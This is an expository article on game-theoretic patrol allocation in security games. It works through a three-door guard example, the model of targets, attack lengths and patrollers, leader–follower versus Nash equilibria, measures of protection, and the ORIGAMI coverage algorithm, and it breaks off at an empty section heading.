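# Optimal patrol allocation in security games with many targets

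## The patrolling problem and how it is modelled

In a patrolling problem, a defender moves a few patrollers among many targets, while an intruder picks one target and tries to finish an attack there before a patroller arrives. Patrolling problems belong to security games, the branch of game theory that studies how to allocate scarce protection against an opponent who reacts to it. The first applications were police beats, airports and perimeter fences, and more recent ones include banks of surveillance cameras and software running on remote machines.

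### Three doors and one guard

A small example shows most of what makes the problem hard. *Strategy Synthesis in Adversarial Patrolling Games* (Brázdil, Hliněný and colleagues, 2015) describes a guard watching a single screen that can show the camera feed from only one door at a time. Suppose there are three equally important doors. In each time step the guard looks at one door and can then switch to any other. A break-in takes two steps, and the guard stops it by looking at that door during either step.

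Suppose first that the guard checks doors 1, 2 and 3 in order, then repeats the route. An intruder who has watched for a while waits until the guard has finished with door 1, then starts on it. By the time the guard has checked doors 2 and 3 and returned, the intruder is inside. Every other fixed schedule also always fails against this intruder. The guard sees at most two doors in any two steps, so at least one door goes unwatched, and an intruder who knows the order knows which one.

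The same thing happens at larger scale, even with routes that seem excellent. In *Multi-Robot Adversarial Patrolling* (2011), Agmon, Kaminka and Kraus describe four robots circling a 100-metre fence at one metre per second. If the robots are evenly spaced, one passes each point every 25 seconds, and no other arrangement visits the least-visited point more often. But an intruder who needs 20 seconds to get through can start just after one robot passes and finish five seconds before the next arrives.

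So the guard has to randomise. A strategy is a rule, possibly involving chance, that determines where the patrollers go next given what has happened so far. The simplest random rule for the three doors is to pick one uniformly in each step. The guard then catches a break-in in the first step with probability 1/3. If that fails, the guard has another 1/3 chance in the second step, so the total probability of catching it is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 5/9. Even an intruder who knows this rule perfectly succeeds with probability only 4/9. If the defender loses 1 from a successful break-in, the expected damage (the loss times its probability) is 4/9.

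Never checking the same door twice in a row lowers the guard's chance of catching the intruder from 5/9 to 1/2, even though a repeated check seems wasteful. The intruder attacks the door that the guard has just left. The guard cannot return to it in the first step and returns in the second with probability 1/2. At the other two doors, the chance of catching an intruder rises to 3/4, but this does not help the guard because the intruder chooses which door to attack.

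A better rule depends on whether the step is even or odd. In even steps the guard looks at door 1 with probability 0.618 and otherwise at door 3. In odd steps the guard looks at door 2 with probability 0.618 and otherwise at door 3. Any two consecutive steps include one even and one odd step, so doors 1 and 2 each get exactly one look with probability 0.618. An intruder at door 3 escapes only if the guard skips that door in both steps, which happens with probability 0.618 × 0.618 = 0.382. All three doors therefore have the same protection, 0.618, regardless of when the intruder starts or where the guard last looked. The exact figure is (√5 − 1)/2, and Brázdil and colleagues report that no strategy does better.

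### The general model

The general version used here comes from *Synthesizing Efficient Solutions for Patrolling Problems in the Internet Environment* (Brázdil, Kučera and Řehák, 2018). There are n targets. Each has a value α, the defender's loss if an attack on it succeeds, and an attack length d, the number of time steps an intruder needs to complete the attack. The defender has k patrollers, where k ≤ n. The detection probability p is the chance that one visit to a target under attack discovers or stops the attack.

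The defender controls all the patrollers centrally and remembers every earlier visit. In each time step, the defender selects k different targets, usually with some randomness, and sends one patroller to each. A visit takes the whole step. In the basic model, a patroller can go from any target to any other for the next step, as the guard can with cameras. If patrollers have to walk or drive, the planner must add a map of permitted moves and travel times.

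Between steps the intruder either waits or attacks. If the intruder attacks a target with attack length d, only visits in the next d steps count. A visit that has just ended does not count, so the moment after a patroller leaves is attractive to the intruder. On each visit that counts, the patroller discovers the attack with probability p, independently of the other visits. If there are c such visits, the attack succeeds with probability (1 − p)^c and the expected damage is α(1 − p)^c. With p = 0.7 and two visits, for example, the attack succeeds 9% of the time, and a target worth 100 suffers an expected damage of 9. When p = 1, a single visit is enough to discover the attack.

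Independence is a convenient but sometimes doubtful assumption. An image analyser that misses an intruder because of bad light may well miss the same intruder a second later, so repeated visits raise the chance of detection by less than the formula predicts. Detection also need not mean that anybody notices the attack. When a server protects a program on a customer's machine by replacing parts of it, the update stops an attack in progress without revealing it, and Brázdil and colleagues treat that as p = 1.

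The intruder attacks at most once, and the damage is zero if there is no attack. Kempe, Schulman and Tamuz (2016), in *Quasi-regular sequences and optimal schedules for security games*, justify the limit of one attack by supposing that an attack is disruptive enough to end the game, after which the defender draws a fresh schedule. Alpern, Morton and Papadaki (2011), in *Patrolling games*, argue that there is no point in patrolling unless one assumes an attack will happen, even if attacks are rare and the assumption seems too pessimistic. They add that the real aim may be deterrence, which only requires making an attack less rewarding than one somewhere else. Even then, working out what an attack would yield is the main part of the problem.

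In the basic model the patrol has no set end, so the intruder can wait indefinitely for a good moment. In *Memory Assignment for Finite-Memory Strategies in Adversarial Patrolling Games*, Kůr, Musil and Řehák (2025) recommend an unbounded patrol for round-the-clock surveillance and a bounded one for something like a ranger's eight-hour shift. They also describe targets where the loss grows with every step until a patroller arrives, as with a fire or a punctured fuel tank. Such targets need a different damage formula, because in the basic model the defender loses nothing if a patroller stops an attack in its last step.

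### What the intruder knows

An intruder might know the strategy, meaning the rule and its probabilities, and might also see where the patrollers are and where they have been. The intruder never knows the outcome of random draws that the defender has yet to make. If the intruder could foresee those draws, the patrol would be as predictable as a fixed route, so a defender who generates them by computer has to keep the generator's seed secret. Kůr and colleagues let the intruder know as much as this limit allows. Their intruder learns a patroller's next destination as soon as the patroller sets out, but nothing about the choice after that.

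Kempe and colleagues and *Robust Patrol in a Dispersed Environment* (Mellor, Glazebrook and colleagues, 2026) assume instead that the intruder knows the guard's strategy but cannot see the guard's position. The difference matters a good deal in the three-door example. If the guard walks the fixed cycle 1, 2, 3 from a secret, randomly chosen starting door, the guard catches the intruder with probability 2/3, because the break-in takes two steps and each door is checked once every three steps, at a time the intruder cannot predict. No patrol can do better, by a simple argument from Alpern and colleagues. The intruder can pick a door at random, and the guard can reach only two of the three in time.

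Keeping the guard's position secret therefore raises protection by about five percentage points here, from 0.618 to 0.667. If the secret leaks, however, protection under the cycle falls to zero, while the clock rule still gives 0.618. This is the main reason to assume the best-informed intruder. An intruder who knows less cannot reduce protection below the level calculated under that assumption. Brázdil and colleagues recommend the assumption whenever the intruder's real abilities are unknown, and they note that positions could leak from a computer system through, for example, analysis of network traffic or malware on the defender's server.

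The floor has a price. Agmon, Sadov and colleagues (2008), in *The Impact of Adversarial Knowledge on Adversarial Planning in Perimeter Patrol*, measured it for robots on a perimeter with 12 empty segments between neighbouring robots and a break-in lasting 11 steps. Robots that never turn round detect every break-in at 11 of the segments and none at the twelfth. Robots that reverse at random, with the probability that best protects the weakest segment, behave quite differently:

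| Patrol | Detection at the weakest segment | Average over all segments |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed direction | 0 | 0.9166 |
| Random reversals | 0.4287 | 0.575 |

Against an intruder who knows nothing about the patrol and picks a segment at random, the average chance of detection across segments matters, and Agmon and colleagues prove that the fixed patrol is best. They also had 68 people play the intruder in a computer game. When players could watch the robots for a long time, the patrol with random reversals did substantially better than the alternatives. When players had no information, that patrol did very badly and the fixed one did best. When players watched only briefly, the best patrol was a compromise designed to raise average detection while reducing the differences between segments.

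Agmon, Kraus and colleagues make the fair point that a real intruder has partial knowledge. A defender with good evidence about what intruders can see might reasonably plan for something milder than the worst case. But intruders can learn more by waiting and watching, and the defender usually cannot tell how long they have been watching.

### Where the problem came from

Early patrol planning models did not include criminals who respond to patrols. In *A Patrol Car Allocation Model* (1976), Chaiken and Dormont presented a computer program for determining how many police cars each district of a city needed at different hours of the day. Nearly all the earlier programs they reviewed treated calls for service as random arrivals at given rates, according to *A Patrol Car Allocation Model: Background* (1978). Chelst's *An Algorithm for Deploying a Crime Directed (Tactical) Patrol Force* (1978)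 came closer to the present problem. Its method divides patrol units among high-crime regions to maximise the weighted chance of intercepting a crime, and in Chelst's example it did significantly better than allocating units in proportion to crime rates. However, the method takes crime rates as fixed, so it does not account for burglars moving to another street when police arrive on theirs.

In the 2000s researchers began to model an intruder who responds to the defender. They used a leader–follower game, in which the defender commits to a strategy and the intruder then picks the best reply. The best-known early use was at Los Angeles International Airport, where police began to randomise road checkpoints in August 2007 with a program based on such a game, as Pita, Jain and colleagues (2008) report in *Deployed ARMOR Protection*. They stress that randomising equally across targets is not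 enough, because a target where an attack could kill people should get more attention than one where it would only cost money.

Checkpoints stay in place for a while, but work on robot patrols around the same time introduced defenders who keep moving and attacks that take time. In 2011, Alpern and colleagues gave the game its general form, in which a patroller walks between connected places in a network and an intruder needs several uninterrupted periods at one of them to complete an attack.

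The standard methods wrote the game as a mathematical programme that grew with the number of targets, so they could not handle a system with millions of cameras. In 2015 Brázdil and colleagues showed that when every target is reachable in one step, the defender can split the targets into small groups, solve each group, and combine the answers. The computing time then depends on the number of digits needed to record how many targets have each attack length, so it barely grows as targets are added. The 2018 version added targets of unequal value, imperfect detection and several patrollers, and was tested on games with more than 23 million targets.

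### What a planner has to collect

All the calculations start from the same short list of inputs.

| Input | Symbol | In the three-door case |
|---|---|---|
| Number of targets | n | 3 |
| Loss if an attack on each target succeeds | α | 1 for every door |
| Time needed to complete an attack on each target | d | 2 steps |
| Number of patrollers | k | 1 |
| Chance that one visit stops an attack | p | 1 |
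| Duration of a visit, which sets the time step | | one look at the screen |
| Possible moves between targets, with travel times | | any door to any door, no travel time |
| What the intruder can observe | | the strategy and all of the guard's positions so far |
| Duration of the patrol | | no end |

The time step should be chosen first, because d is measured in time steps. If a visit takes a tenth of a second, a 20-second break-in has an attack length of 200. Visits should also take nearly the same time at every target, because each counts as one step. Measuring α in dollars or points gives the same plan, but the whole allocation depends on the ratios between targets, which are partly a matter of judgement. Chelst gave the same warning about crime weights in 1978, along with two others that still apply: the descriptive data are hard to estimate, and the frequencies are likely to change.

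The attack length needs particular care because it depends on the intruder's skill and the defender can only guess it. Suppose the defender in the three-door case assumes that a break-in takes two steps, but it takes only one. Under the clock rule, the guard never checks door 2 in an even step, so an intruder who attacks it then is certain to get in. A guard who picked a door uniformly at random would still catch that intruder one time in three.

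## Choosing the equilibrium and the measure of protection

After collecting the inputs, the defender needs a way to rank plans. The ranking depends on how the defender expects the intruder to respond to a plan and how the defender measures the loss. Changing either can change which plan ranks first, even with three doors and one guard.

### When the defender moves first

In a leader–follower (Stackelberg) equilibrium, the leader, here the defender, commits to the strategy that gives it the best outcome, taking into account the follower's best reply to each possible strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own, and it has no order of moves. It suits cases where the intruder must act without knowing the defender's plan.

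The simplest case is a zero-sum game, where the intruder's gain equals the defender's loss. The intruder's best reply is also the one that hurts the defender most, so the defender maximises the worst-case payoff. Ties don't matter, because replies that are equally good for the intruder are equally bad for the defender. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, note that the Nash and leader–follower solutions agree in finite two-player zero-sum games. The defender therefore loses nothing by announcing the strategy, as long as the random draws stay secret.

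Bhargav, Ghasemi and Sundaram (2026) rely on this agreement in *A Unified Framework for Joint Sensor Placement and Scheduling for Intrusion Detection*. In their model, the defender turns cameras while the intruder picks a path, and neither sees the other's choice, but the solution would also work for a defender who moved first. They add that the defender does no worse if the intruder plays imperfectly.

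### When the two sides value targets differently

A real intruder's gain from an attack may not equal the defender's loss. Attacking has drawbacks for the intruder that the defender does not share, and a target of little practical importance may have great propaganda value. The game is then no longer zero-sum, and the order of moves can matter a great deal. Korzhyk and colleagues illustrate this with a small game. The first number in each cell is the leader's payoff and the second is the follower's.

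| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players choose at the same time, the leader does better with a than with b, whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and plays c, so the leader gets 1. If the leader instead commits to playing a or b with equal probability, the follower gets 1/2 from either c or d, and the leader gets 2.5 if the follower picks d.

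The follower picks d because the strong form of the leader–follower equilibrium assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. The weak form assumes the opposite, and under it this game has no equilibrium because the leader has no best strategy. If the leader plays b slightly more than half the time, the follower strictly prefers d and the leader gets just under 2.5. Moving closer to one half always increases the leader's payoff, but at exactly one half the follower switches to c and the payoff drops to 0.5.

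*On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018) explains that researchers adopted the strong form mainly because the weak form may not exist. Those researchers defended the strong form's generous assumption by arguing that the defender can always make a tiny change so that the intruder strictly prefers the convenient reply. That works in the table above, but the paper shows that it can fail when one patroller's route covers several targets. In one of its examples, a single patroller either takes a route that protects targets 1, 2 and 3 or stays at target 4.

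| Target | Defender's payoff if guarded / unguarded | Intruder's payoff if guarded / unguarded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 / −1 | −1 / 1 |
| 2 | 100 / 0 | −2 / 2 |
| 3 | 2 / −2 | −3 / 3 |
| 4 | 30 / −3 | −8 / 4 |

In the strong equilibrium, the patroller takes the route half the time. The intruder then expects 0 from targets 1, 2 and 3 and −2 from target 4. The strong equilibrium assumes that the intruder chooses target 2, which gives the defender 50. However, no patrol plan makes target 2 the intruder's only best choice. If the patroller takes the route less than half the time, the intruder prefers target 3. If the patroller takes it a little more than half the time, the intruder prefers target 1. Either way, the defender gets about 0. The defender can secure at most about 8.8, by taking the route slightly more than 9/14 of the time so that the intruder strictly prefers target 4.

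Guo and colleagues generated random games with 400 to 800 targets and three or five patrollers. Depending on the setting, the defender's payoff in the strong equilibrium was higher than the defender could secure in 18% to 38% of games, and in 4% to 14% a different strategy would have secured more than the equilibrium strategy. A defender who used the equilibrium payoff to decide how many guards to hire could hire too few.

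This problem disappears if the patroller can skip any target on a route while still protecting the others. The defender can then slightly lower the coverage of the target it prefers to see attacked (the probability that a patroller is guarding it at a given moment), so that the intruder strictly prefers to attack it. Guo and colleagues prove that under this condition the defender can achieve the payoff promised by the strong equilibrium, provided that the target's coverage is above zero to begin with. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) caution in *Pure or Unstable* that a randomised strong equilibrium exactly at the tie is almost always fragile unless the game is zero-sum.

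### When the order of moves makes no difference

Korzhyk and colleagues ask what a defender should do when they cannot tell whether the intruder has studied the plan. If patrollers can skip targets, the defender can use any strong leader–follower strategy against either kind of intruder. Korzhyk and colleagues assume that the intruder attacks one target and that the defender's result depends only on whether that target is guarded, but they allow the two sides' values to differ. They first prove that the defender's Nash strategies are exactly those that minimise the intruder's best expected gain, and then that, when skipping is allowed, every strong leader–follower strategy is one of these.

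The second proof is by contradiction. Suppose a leader–follower plan leaves the intruder with more than the minimum gain. The defender could instead take a plan that achieves the minimum and skip just enough visits to make the targets the intruder preferred under the original plan slightly more attractive than all others. The intruder would still attack one of those targets, but each would have more coverage than in the original plan. The defender would be better off, so the original plan cannot have been the best one to commit to.

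Without skipping, the two solutions can differ widely. In another example from Korzhyk and colleagues, a patroller guards either targets 1 and 2 together or targets 3 and 4 together. An attack on target 1 earns the defender 10 if the target is guarded and 9 if it is not, while an attack on target 2 loses the defender 2 if guarded and 3 if not. The intruder never finds targets 3 and 4 worth attacking. A defender who moves first guards the first pair only half the time, because more coverage would drive the intruder from target 1 to target 2, and earns 9.5 on average. In the Nash equilibrium the defender cannot influence the intruder's choice and so has no reason to guard targets 3 and 4. The patroller always guards the first pair, the intruder attacks target 2, and the defender gets −2.

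The agreement also breaks down if the intruder can attack several targets at once. Suppose the defender loses 11 if a certain target is attacked while unguarded and 10 if it is attacked while guarded. Guarding it barely reduces the loss from an attack, but may persuade the intruder to attack elsewhere. In an example with two simultaneous attacks, Korzhyk and colleagues find that the defender guards such a target two-thirds of the time under the leader–follower plan and never under the Nash plan.

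Airport checkpoints meet the skipping condition because each one protects a single place, but air marshals do not, because they have to fly complete tours. A marshal could in principle sit out one leg as an ordinary passenger, but this would work only if the intruder believed that the marshal would not step in during a hijacking.

All of this requires the defender to know the intruder's values, and a mistake about them can greatly reduce the defender's gain. Korzhyk and colleagues give a game with one guard and three targets that are equally attractive to the intruder. The defender gains 1, 2 or 3 by catching the intruder at targets 1, 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. Under the leader–follower plan, the defender guards each target a third of the time. If the intruder goes to target 3, as the strong form assumes, the defender's expected gain is 1. If the intruder slightly prefers target 1, the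 expected gain falls to 1/3. A defender who ignores the intruder's values and maximises the worst-case expected gain guards the targets with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, and expects to gain 6/11 wherever the intruder goes.

So the defender can hope for 1 and risk getting 1/3, or guarantee 6/11. Unless there is good evidence about what the intruder wants, the guaranteed value seems the better basis for a patrol plan. The general model also calculates this value, since it measures every attack by the defender's loss α. Its patrolling results do not carry over to games where the players value the same target differently. Brázdil and colleagues state that their 2015 theorems extend to targets of unequal value, but not to such games.

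### From damage to a level of protection

The expected damage α(1 − p)^c depends on c, the number of visits during the attack. That number is usually random, so the defender averages over it. Brázdil and colleagues turn the result into a score in which higher is better. Write η for the defender's strategy, π for the intruder's and α_max for the highest target value. Then:

- Lev(η, π) = α_max − expected damage when η meets π
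- Lev(η) = the infimum of Lev(η, π) over all intruder strategies π
- Lev_k = the supremum of Lev(η) over all strategies η for k patrollers

Lev(η) is the level of protection that strategy η provides, and Lev_k is the best level that k patrollers can achieve. The level ranges from 0, when the intruder is sure to succeed at the most valuable target, to α_max, when no attack can succeed.

The infimum is the greatest lower bound, which may differ from a minimum because the intruder can wait forever. If a guard's attention to one door slowly declines towards some limit, each later attack does a little better than the one before, and none is best. The infimum is the level of protection that the intruder can approach but never push below. The supremum is the corresponding bound for the defender.

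For the three doors, α_max is 1. Choosing a door uniformly in each step leaves an expected damage of 4/9, so the level of protection is 5/9. Suppose each look succeeds only with probability 0.7. The guard looks at the attacked door zero, one or two times, with probabilities 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9. The expected damage is then 4/9 + 4/9 × 0.3 + 1/9 × 0.09 = 0.588, and the level of protection falls to 0.412.

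It is easy to check whether a different tendency to repeat would help. Let r be the probability that the guard looks at the same door again, with the other two doors equally likely otherwise, and suppose again that every look succeeds. The chances of stopping an attack are:

- at the door that the guard has just left: (1 + r²)/2
- at either of the other doors: (1 − r)(3 + r)/4

The first expression rises with r and the second falls. The intruder chooses the door where the chance of being caught is lower, so the guard does best when the two chances are equal. This happens at r = 1/3, which is the uniform rule and gives a 5/9 chance of catching the intruder. A guard who never repeats a door (r = 0) has a 1/2 chance. Doing better than 5/9 requires a different kind of rule, such as the clock rule, which gives 0.618.

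These calculations consider only the worst moment to attack, which is enough here because every situation recurs. In general, a strategy might have a weak moment that arises too rarely for the intruder to count on it. Brázdil and colleagues proved in 2015 that an optimal strategy has no such moments. After every sequence of visits that can occur, it protects every target at least to the level of the game's overall value.

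### Does a best strategy exist?

There may be no strategy that attains the supremum, as the game with the weak tie-breaking rule showed. A patrol without a set end has infinitely many possible strategies, so the standard theorems about finite games do not guarantee that an optimal one exists. Brázdil and colleagues proved in 2015 that the defender always has an optimal strategy, for any map of permitted moves. They build it as the limit of ever better strategies.

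By the definition of the supremum, there is a sequence of strategies in which the first has a value within 1 of the supremum, the second within 1/2, the third within 1/3, and so on. These strategies may have nothing else in common, so their probabilities can vary widely from one to the next.

Next, we list all possible histories, meaning finite sequences of visits. After the first history, each strategy gives a set of probabilities for the next move. These are numbers between 0 and 1, so they converge along some infinite subsequence of the strategies. Within it, we find a further subsequence whose probabilities also converge after the second history, and we continue down the list. Taking one strategy from each successive subsequence gives a single sequence whose probabilities converge after every history. The limits form a strategy, σ*.

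It remains to show that σ* is optimal. Suppose its value is below the best value by some δ > 0. Then some intruder strategy limits σ* to at most the best value minus δ/2. The probability that this intruder starts an attack after step i shrinks to zero as i grows, so an intruder who follows the same strategy but gives up after a suitably late step still limits σ* to at most the best value minus δ/4. Only finitely many steps now matter, and over those steps the strategies in the sequence become almost identical to σ*. The same intruder therefore keeps all strategies far enough along the sequence at least δ/8 below the best value. This contradicts the assumption that their values come arbitrarily close to the best value.

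The result also holds for targets of unequal value, and the 2018 paper extends it to k patrollers "by standard arguments". The proof does not show what an optimal strategy looks like. Earlier researchers had claimed that remembering some fixed number of recent visits would be enough. Brázdil and colleagues refuted this with an example of five targets, two with attack length 2 and three with attack length 3. The optimal strategy uses two loops, one through each group, which both advance at every step, and a coin toss decides which loop's current target to visit. After a long run of visits to one group, a guard who remembers only recent visits can lose track of the current place in the other loop. That paper left open whether a finite memory of some kind is always enough.

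### Near-optimal strategies and misleading percentages

In practice, a strategy only has to be close to optimal. Brázdil and colleagues call a strategy δ-optimal if Lev(η) ≥ Lev_k − δ. δ has the same unit as the target values, so if those are in dollars, the expected damage under a 500-optimal strategy is at most $500 above the lowest possible. The 2015 paper shows how to construct a δ-optimal strategy with finite memory for any δ > 0, although the computing time can be exponential.

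A planner can compare games with different values by dividing the shortfall by the best level. This gives the relative deviation from the optimum, (Lev_k − Lev(η))/Lev_k. Lev_k is often not known exactly, but an upper bound can take its place. The calculated deviation is then at least as large as the true one.

Relative deviation can nevertheless make a poor plan look good, because protection is defined as the highest target value minus the expected damage. Suppose the most valuable target is worth 100, the best plan has an expected damage of 1, and another plan has an expected damage of 2. Their levels of protection are 99 and 98, so the second plan is only about 1% below the optimum even though it doubles the expected damage.

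Adding a target can shrink the percentage difference between two rules' levels of protection, even if it doesn't change the damage under either rule. For the three doors, the uniform rule's level of protection is 10% below the clock rule's, and its expected damage is 16% higher. If we add a vault worth 1,000 with a second guard who never leaves it, the expected damage under each rule stays the same, but the levels of protection become 999.556 for the uniform rule and 999.618 for the clock rule, a difference of about 0.006%. Reports that give a level of protection should therefore also give the expected damage, for both the plan and the best known alternative.

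### Other ways to count the loss

If all targets have equal value, maximising the level of protection is the same as maximising the probability of stopping an attack. This probability is a suitable measure for attacks that achieve nothing until they are complete, such as breaking through a door or working out how a protected program operates. If the targets differ in value, the natural measure is expected damage.

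Bhargav and colleagues also start from the probability of missing an intruder, but use its negative logarithm as the payoff. This turns a product over many sensors into a sum, which is easier to compute. The two measures give the same ranking when each plan is a single fixed arrangement of cameras, but they can give different rankings when plans are randomised. Suppose each look detects an intruder with probability 0.9. One plan always gives a target one look and misses 10% of intruders. Another gives it three looks half the time and none otherwise, and misses just over 50%. With logarithms to base 10, the first plan scores 1 and the second scores 1.5, so the plan that misses five times as many intruders gets the higher average score. A defender who cares about the number of intruders missed should check that number directly.

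Klaška, Musil and colleagues (2022), in *Minimizing Expected Intrusion Detection Time in Adversarial Patrolling*, study fires and other attacks that do harm from the start. They take α to be the damage per unit of time, so the expected damage is α times the expected time until a patroller arrives. The defender minimises the expected damage for the worst-case target and time of attack. Klaška and colleagues prove that an optimal strategy exists here too, again as a limit of better and better strategies.

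Klaška and colleagues show why minimising the average gap between visits can leave targets poorly protected. Suppose a guard alternates between two targets. The average and longest gaps at each target are both two steps. If the guard instead stays put with probability 0.99 at each step and otherwise switches, the average gap is still two steps, because many one-step gaps offset a few very long ones. But an intruder who attacks the unattended target has 100 steps on average before the guard arrives.

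A third possibility is that the intruder collects something over time and keeps it only by leaving before a patroller comes. Kempe and colleagues have in mind crop thieves, poachers and intruders who lurk in a computer network, perhaps because the database is too large to copy quickly. An intruder who stays for time t at a target of value α gains αt if no visit occurs in that time and nothing otherwise, whereas the damage a fire does before it is discovered is permanent. The intruder's expected gain is αt times the probability of no visit. Staying longer increases both the possible gain and the risk of a visit, so the intruder chooses t to maximize the expected gain.

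The best plan depends on which of these measures is used. The table shows the results of all three measures for the three doors, with an intruder who can see where the guard has been, unlike the intruder in Kempe and colleagues' model. Each door has value 1, every look succeeds, and time runs in whole steps.

| Guard's rule | Chance of stopping a two-step attack | Longest expected time to discovery | Highest expected gain for an intruder who can leave |
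|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cycle 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Uniform choice | 0.556 | 3 | 0.889 |
| Never the same door twice in a row | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Clock rule | 0.618 | 3.24 | 1.15 |

The clock rule is the best of the four at stopping a two-step break-in but the worst at finding a fire quickly, because it never looks at door 1 in an odd step or at door 2 in an even one. The uniform rule does best against the thief who can leave.

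No patrol rule can bring the longest expected time to discovery below three steps. Over a long patrol with one visit per step, the gaps between visits to each door add up to the length of the patrol, so the average gap across the three doors is three steps. At some point the guard must therefore leave a door with an expected absence of at least three steps, and the intruder can strike then. A fixed cycle returns to each door every three steps, so it is optimal against fire at three equally valuable doors but gives no protection against a break-in that takes two steps.

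## Dividing coverage when an attack takes a single moment

The allocation problem is simplest when an attack succeeds or fails at once and each patroller guards a single target. The defender can then make a fresh random draw for every time step, so an intruder who has watched the earlier steps learns nothing about the next one. The defender only has to choose each target's coverage c, the probability that it is guarded, and the coverages can add up to at most k, the number of patrollers. If guarding a target always stops an attack on it, an attack on a target of value α causes expected damage α(1 − c).

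### The equal-gain rule

Suppose for now that the intruder gains exactly what the defender loses. The intruder attacks wherever α(1 − c) is highest, so the defender tries to make that maximum as low as possible. If α(1 − c) is below the maximum at some covered target, the defender can lower the maximum by taking a little coverage from that target and spreading it over the targets where α(1 − c) is highest. In the best plan, therefore, every covered target has the same expected damage, D. Targets worth less than D get no coverage, because the intruder would gain less than D there even if they were unguarded.

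Holding the damage down to D takes a coverage of 1 − D/α at each target worth more than D. If there are m such targets, their coverages add up to k when

D = (m − k) / (sum of 1/α over the m targets)

The right m is the one for which the m most valuable targets are all worth more than D and the rest are not.

Take four targets worth 10, 6, 3 and 1, and one patroller. Covering the top two gives D = 1/(1/10 + 1/6) = 3.75. The third target is worth only 3, so leaving it open is safe. Trying to cover three targets would give D = 2/0.6 = 3.33, which is more than the third target is worth, so m = 3 is wrong. The same calculation for two and three patrollers gives:

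| Patrollers | Coverage of 10 | Coverage of 6 | Coverage of 3 | Coverage of 1 | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 0.833 | 0.722 | 0.444 | 0 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 0.938 | 0.896 | 0.792 | 0.375 | 0.625 |

With a second patroller, the third target also needs coverage, because the expected damage elsewhere has dropped below 3. The first patroller reduces the damage by 6.25, the second by 2.08 and the third by 1.04. An extra patroller never reduces the damage by more than the previous one did, because more targets need coverage as D falls.

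Simpler rules do a good deal worse on these four targets:

| Rule | Damage with one patroller | Damage with two |
|---|---|---|
| Same coverage everywhere | 7.5 | 5 |
| Always guard the most valuable targets | 6 | 3 |
| Coverage in proportion to value | 5 | 2.4 |
| Equal gain | 3.75 | 1.67 |

Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Disciplined Bilevel Programming*, make a similar comparison with BLVPY, their open-source Python package for problems in which one party must anticipate another's best reply. On one randomly generated security game, optimised coverage reduced the defender's expected loss by about 80% compared with uniform coverage and by about 90% compared with none. For the four targets above and two patrollers, the reductions are 67% and 83%. These percentages depend on how much the targets differ, so they are a poor guide to other games. If all targets are worth the same, uniform coverage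 is already optimal. Zhu and Boedecker also assume that the intruder breaks ties in the defender's favour, which makes their figures somewhat optimistic.

When a planner must respect further limits, such as a minimum coverage at some site, it is easier to use a linear programme. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) gives one with a variable for each target's coverage and another for the defender's payoff.

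### ORIGAMI and the intruder's own payoffs

Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009), in *Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games*, extend the rule to intruders whose gains differ from the defender's losses. The intruder gains u from attacking a certain target if it is unguarded and a smaller amount g if it is guarded. If capture is costly, g is negative. With coverage c the intruder expects u − c(u − g), so holding that expected gain down to x takes a coverage of

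c = (u − x) / (u − g)

Their algorithm, ORIGAMI, requires that extra coverage of a target always makes an attack there better for the defender and worse for the intruder. It works as follows:

1. Sort the targets by u, highest first. Start with only the first target in the attack set (the targets that are equally good for the intruder and better than all others), and with no coverage anywhere.
2. Look at the next target on the list. Calculate how much coverage to add to each target in the attack set so that the intruder's gain there falls to the next target's u.
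3. If enough patrollers remain, and no target would reach a coverage of 1, add that coverage, put the next target in the attack set and return to step 2.
4. If too few patrollers remain, share out what is left in proportion to 1/(u − g), so that the intruder's gain falls equally across the attack set, and stop.
5. If some target would reach a coverage of 1, the intruder's gain there cannot fall below its g. Set the common gain to that g (the highest one, if there are several), recalculate the coverages and stop.

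With two patrollers and the four targets above (where g = 0), the algorithm first gives target 1 a coverage of 0.4, which lowers the intruder's gain there from 10 to 6. Lowering the gain at targets 1 and 2 to 3 takes another 0.8, which brings their coverages to 0.7 and 0.5. Lowering the gain at targets 1, 2 and 3 to 1 would take 1.2 more, but only 0.8 is left. Dividing that 0.8 among them in the ratio 1/10 : 1/6 : 1/3 brings their coverages to 0.833, 0.722 and 0.444, as before. The paper's pseudocode for ORIGAMI has its stopping tests reversed and would end the loop on its first pass, so implementations should follow the paper's prose instead.

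Step 5 matters when guards are unreliable. Suppose a patroller stops an attack only 70% of the time. The intruder still gains 3 on average from attacking a permanently guarded target worth 10, so reducing the gain elsewhere below 3 does not help. Target 1 gets a coverage of 1, target 2 gets 0.714 and target 3 gets none. That uses 1.714 patrollers, and hiring a third would not reduce the damage unless two patrollers could guard the same target at once.

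ORIGAMI finds the defender's best plan without using the defender's payoffs. Kiekintveld and colleagues first prove that no feasible plan can make the intruder attack a target outside ORIGAMI's attack set. To do better, the defender would therefore need the intruder to attack a target in the set that has more coverage than ORIGAMI gives it. If all the patrollers are in use, that coverage has to come from another target in the set, which the intruder would then strictly prefer. If ORIGAMI stopped because a target reached full coverage, that target cannot get any more, and adding coverage to another one makes the intruder avoid it. The defender's payoffs only determine which of the tied targets the intruder is assumed to attack.

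The intruder's payoffs can change the plan a lot. Suppose one reliable patroller guards the four targets, and the defender believes that an intruder caught at target 1 would lose 10. Fear of capture now helps deter attacks there, so ORIGAMI lowers the coverage of target 1 from 0.625 to 0.364. Targets 2 and 3 get 0.545 and 0.091, and the damage the defender expects falls from 3.75 to 2.73. But if the intruder doesn't mind being caught, target 1 is by far the intruder's best choice, and the expected damage is 6.36.

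### How large a game these methods can solve

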